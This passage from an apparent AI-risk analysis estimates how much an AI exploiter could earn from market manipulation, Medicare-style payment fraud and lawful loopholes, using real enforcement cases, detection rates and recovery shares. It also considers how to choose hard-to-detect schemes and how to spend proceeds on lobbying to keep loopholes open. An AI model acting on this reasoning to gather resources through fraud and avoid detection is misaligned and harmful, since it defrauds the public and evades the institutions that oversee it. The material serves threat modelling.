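Schemes in the same market share its limited capacity, so 100 of them can't earn 100 times as much as one. Large schemes also attract attention. Axios' *DOJ boasts record-breaking $14.6B health fraud "takedown"* (2025) describes a transnational group that allegedly bought medical supply companies through straw owners. It billed Medicare $10.6 billion for catheters and other equipment, using the stolen identities of more than a million Americans. Medicare was due to pay about $4.45 billion, but officials blocked all but roughly $41 million. Private insurers that cover costs Medicare leaves to patients, however, paid nearly $1 billion before anyone intervened, according to Asian Journal's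 *FBI uncovers 'largest health care fraud scheme' in U.S. history*.

To include this effect, suppose that the detection rate is 5% plus another five percentage points for every $100 million a scheme earns in a year. The $200 million scheme still has a rate of 15% and takes $1.3 billion in total. Raising its earnings to $300 million a year increases the rate to 20% and the total only to $1.5 billion. At $1 billion a year the total would be $1.8 billion, and no level of earnings would bring it to $2 billion. A strategist who earned $300 million a year and also cut the detection rate by a third would take $2.25 billion. That is 1.7 times the original amount, compared with 2.25 times if the detection rate did not rise with earnings.

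Defenders also learn from each scheme they uncover. If each discovery halved the average life of the next scheme, an exploiter who kept starting new ones would take in total at most twice what the first one yielded, no matter how many followed. Indian regulators responded more quickly to trades resembling Jane Street's, which suggests that defenders do learn this way but doesn't show how fast.

A lawful exploit usually continues after it is discovered, until somebody changes the rule. One of the regulations that Liu and colleagues rebuilt, the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, protects executives who sell shares under a plan made in advance. In 2009 the accounting researcher Alan Jagolinzer published evidence that executives were using such plans to sell before bad news. The SEC took until December 2022 to impose a waiting period between making a plan and selling. A lawful exploit that earned $200 million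 a year would have made $2.6 billion in those 13 years, with nothing to repay. Better concealment would add little, so a strategist would gain only by earning more from the exploit or by delaying the rule change.

### Three institutions compared

The table shows the model's estimates for one scheme run by one exploiter. The low estimates assume the strategist does no better than people whose schemes went badly, and the high ones assume the opportunity stays open for years.

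| Institution | Estimate | Earnings a year | Average life | Share recovered | Net take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid market | Low | $100 million | 1 year | 100% | $0 |
| | Middle | $300 million | 3 years | 50% | $450 million |
| | High | $1 billion | 5 years | 10% | $4.5 billion |
| Narrow rule-based market | Low | $60 million | 2 years | 330% | Loss of about $280 million |
| | Middle | $90 million | 3 years | 50% | $135 million |
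| | High | $250 million | 8 years | 0% | $2 billion |
| Public payment programme | Low | $40 million | 1 year | 50% | $20 million |
| | Middle | $300 million | 10 years | 33% | $2 billion |
| | High | $1.8 billion | 14 years | 0% | $25 billion |

For the liquid market, the middle estimate starts from $200 million a year for two years, somewhat less than SEBI alleges against Jane Street, and raises both figures by half, to $300 million a year for three years. The high estimate assumes an exploiter matches Soros's gain on the pound every year for five years. Even at that rate, manipulating a liquid market looks like a poor choice, because the Medallion fund made more than $100 billion in about three decades by trading on predictions, which it had no need to hide from regulators.

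The narrow market resembles California's electricity auctions. The low estimate is roughly JPMorgan's actual result, and the high estimate is what the bank's traders had hoped to earn by 2018. The middle estimate increases both JPMorgan's earnings and the length of its scheme by half, and assumes a much smaller penalty. With the actual penalty, a scheme of that size would lose about $620 million.

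For the public programme, the low estimate is close to what the catheter scheme got from Medicare. The middle estimate is what the better strategist in the worked example would keep if about a third of the money were recovered, which is the share Germany may have recovered from cum-ex. The high estimate is what a large Medicare Advantage insurer could collect by recording diagnoses as heavily as its rivals for 14 years. An AI without an insurer could not collect this money, however well it planned.

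#### Published estimates

No agency or economist cited here has estimated an AI's take, but several have estimated what people take. GAO put the US government's losses to fraud at $233 billion to $521 billion a year, based on data from 2018 to 2022. The middle estimate for the public programme, $300 million a year, is about 0.1% of the lower figure, so a scheme that large is clearly possible. Global Government Forum's *US federal agencies' estimated improper payments rose to $186bn in 2025* reports a smaller number for a different measure, which includes honest mistakes and omits some vulnerable programmes that made no estimate.

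Recovery could be much lower than the table assumes. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates pandemic unemployment fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion, of which states reported recovering $1.2 billion, or about 1%. At that rate, the public programme's middle estimate would be $3 billion instead of $2 billion. But those losses included many small claims, and investigators would probably try harder to recover $3 billion from a single exploiter.

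Davies and Ormosi estimate that undetected harm from cartels is at least twice as large as detected harm, so by their estimate at most a third of the total is detected. This fits the earlier example, in which authorities discover 5% of cartels a year and another 10% collapse on their own.

### What such sums could buy

Jane Street bought about $520 million of shares and futures on the morning when, according to SEBI, it propped up an Indian index. The middle estimate for the liquid market is nearly that much. Soros's fund sold almost $10 billion of pounds in 1992. Someone with $2 billion could match that by borrowing $8 billion. But Hong Kong's authorities spent $15 billion to defeat speculators in 1998, and a large central bank can spend far more.

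Influencing governments costs less than moving a currency. The broadband industry's campaign against net neutrality cost $4.2 million, so even the middle estimate for the narrow market would cover 32 such campaigns. The middle estimate for the public programme is $2 billion over ten years, or $200 million a year. That is more than any single organisation reported spending on federal lobbying in the United States in 2024, but only about a twentieth of what all organisations together spent.

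Stolen money is hard to spend on lobbying or political donations, because lobbyists must disclose their clients and a sudden large donor attracts questions. But a company that profits lawfully from a loophole can openly spend part of the profit on keeping it open, which makes the scheme last longer in the model.

### The inputs that matter most

For an exploiter with many schemes, the total depends most on the chance that investigators connect them. With 100 schemes, that chance changes the total by a factor of 100. We have no evidence that establishes it for AI. The cartel record comes from investigators who could question executives and offer them leniency, which they can't do with a program whose operator is unknown.

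Whether a single scheme is profitable depends on recovery. In the past cases, recovery ranged from zero to 330%. The law and the quality of financial records probably affect recovery more than the exploiter's skill does.

The detection rate for well-hidden schemes is also unknown. The worked example depends on how much a modest lead in strategy lowers that rate, which no one has measured.

Using an average detection rate understates the expected take. Suppose half of all schemes have a 5% chance of being detected each year and half have a 25% chance. The first kind lasts 20 years on average and the second lasts four, so at $200 million a year the average take is $2.4 billion. Using the average rate of 15% would give only $1.3 billion. A strategist who could tell the two kinds apart would choose only the safer kind and take an average of $4 billion per scheme, without earning more per year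 or hiding the schemes better.
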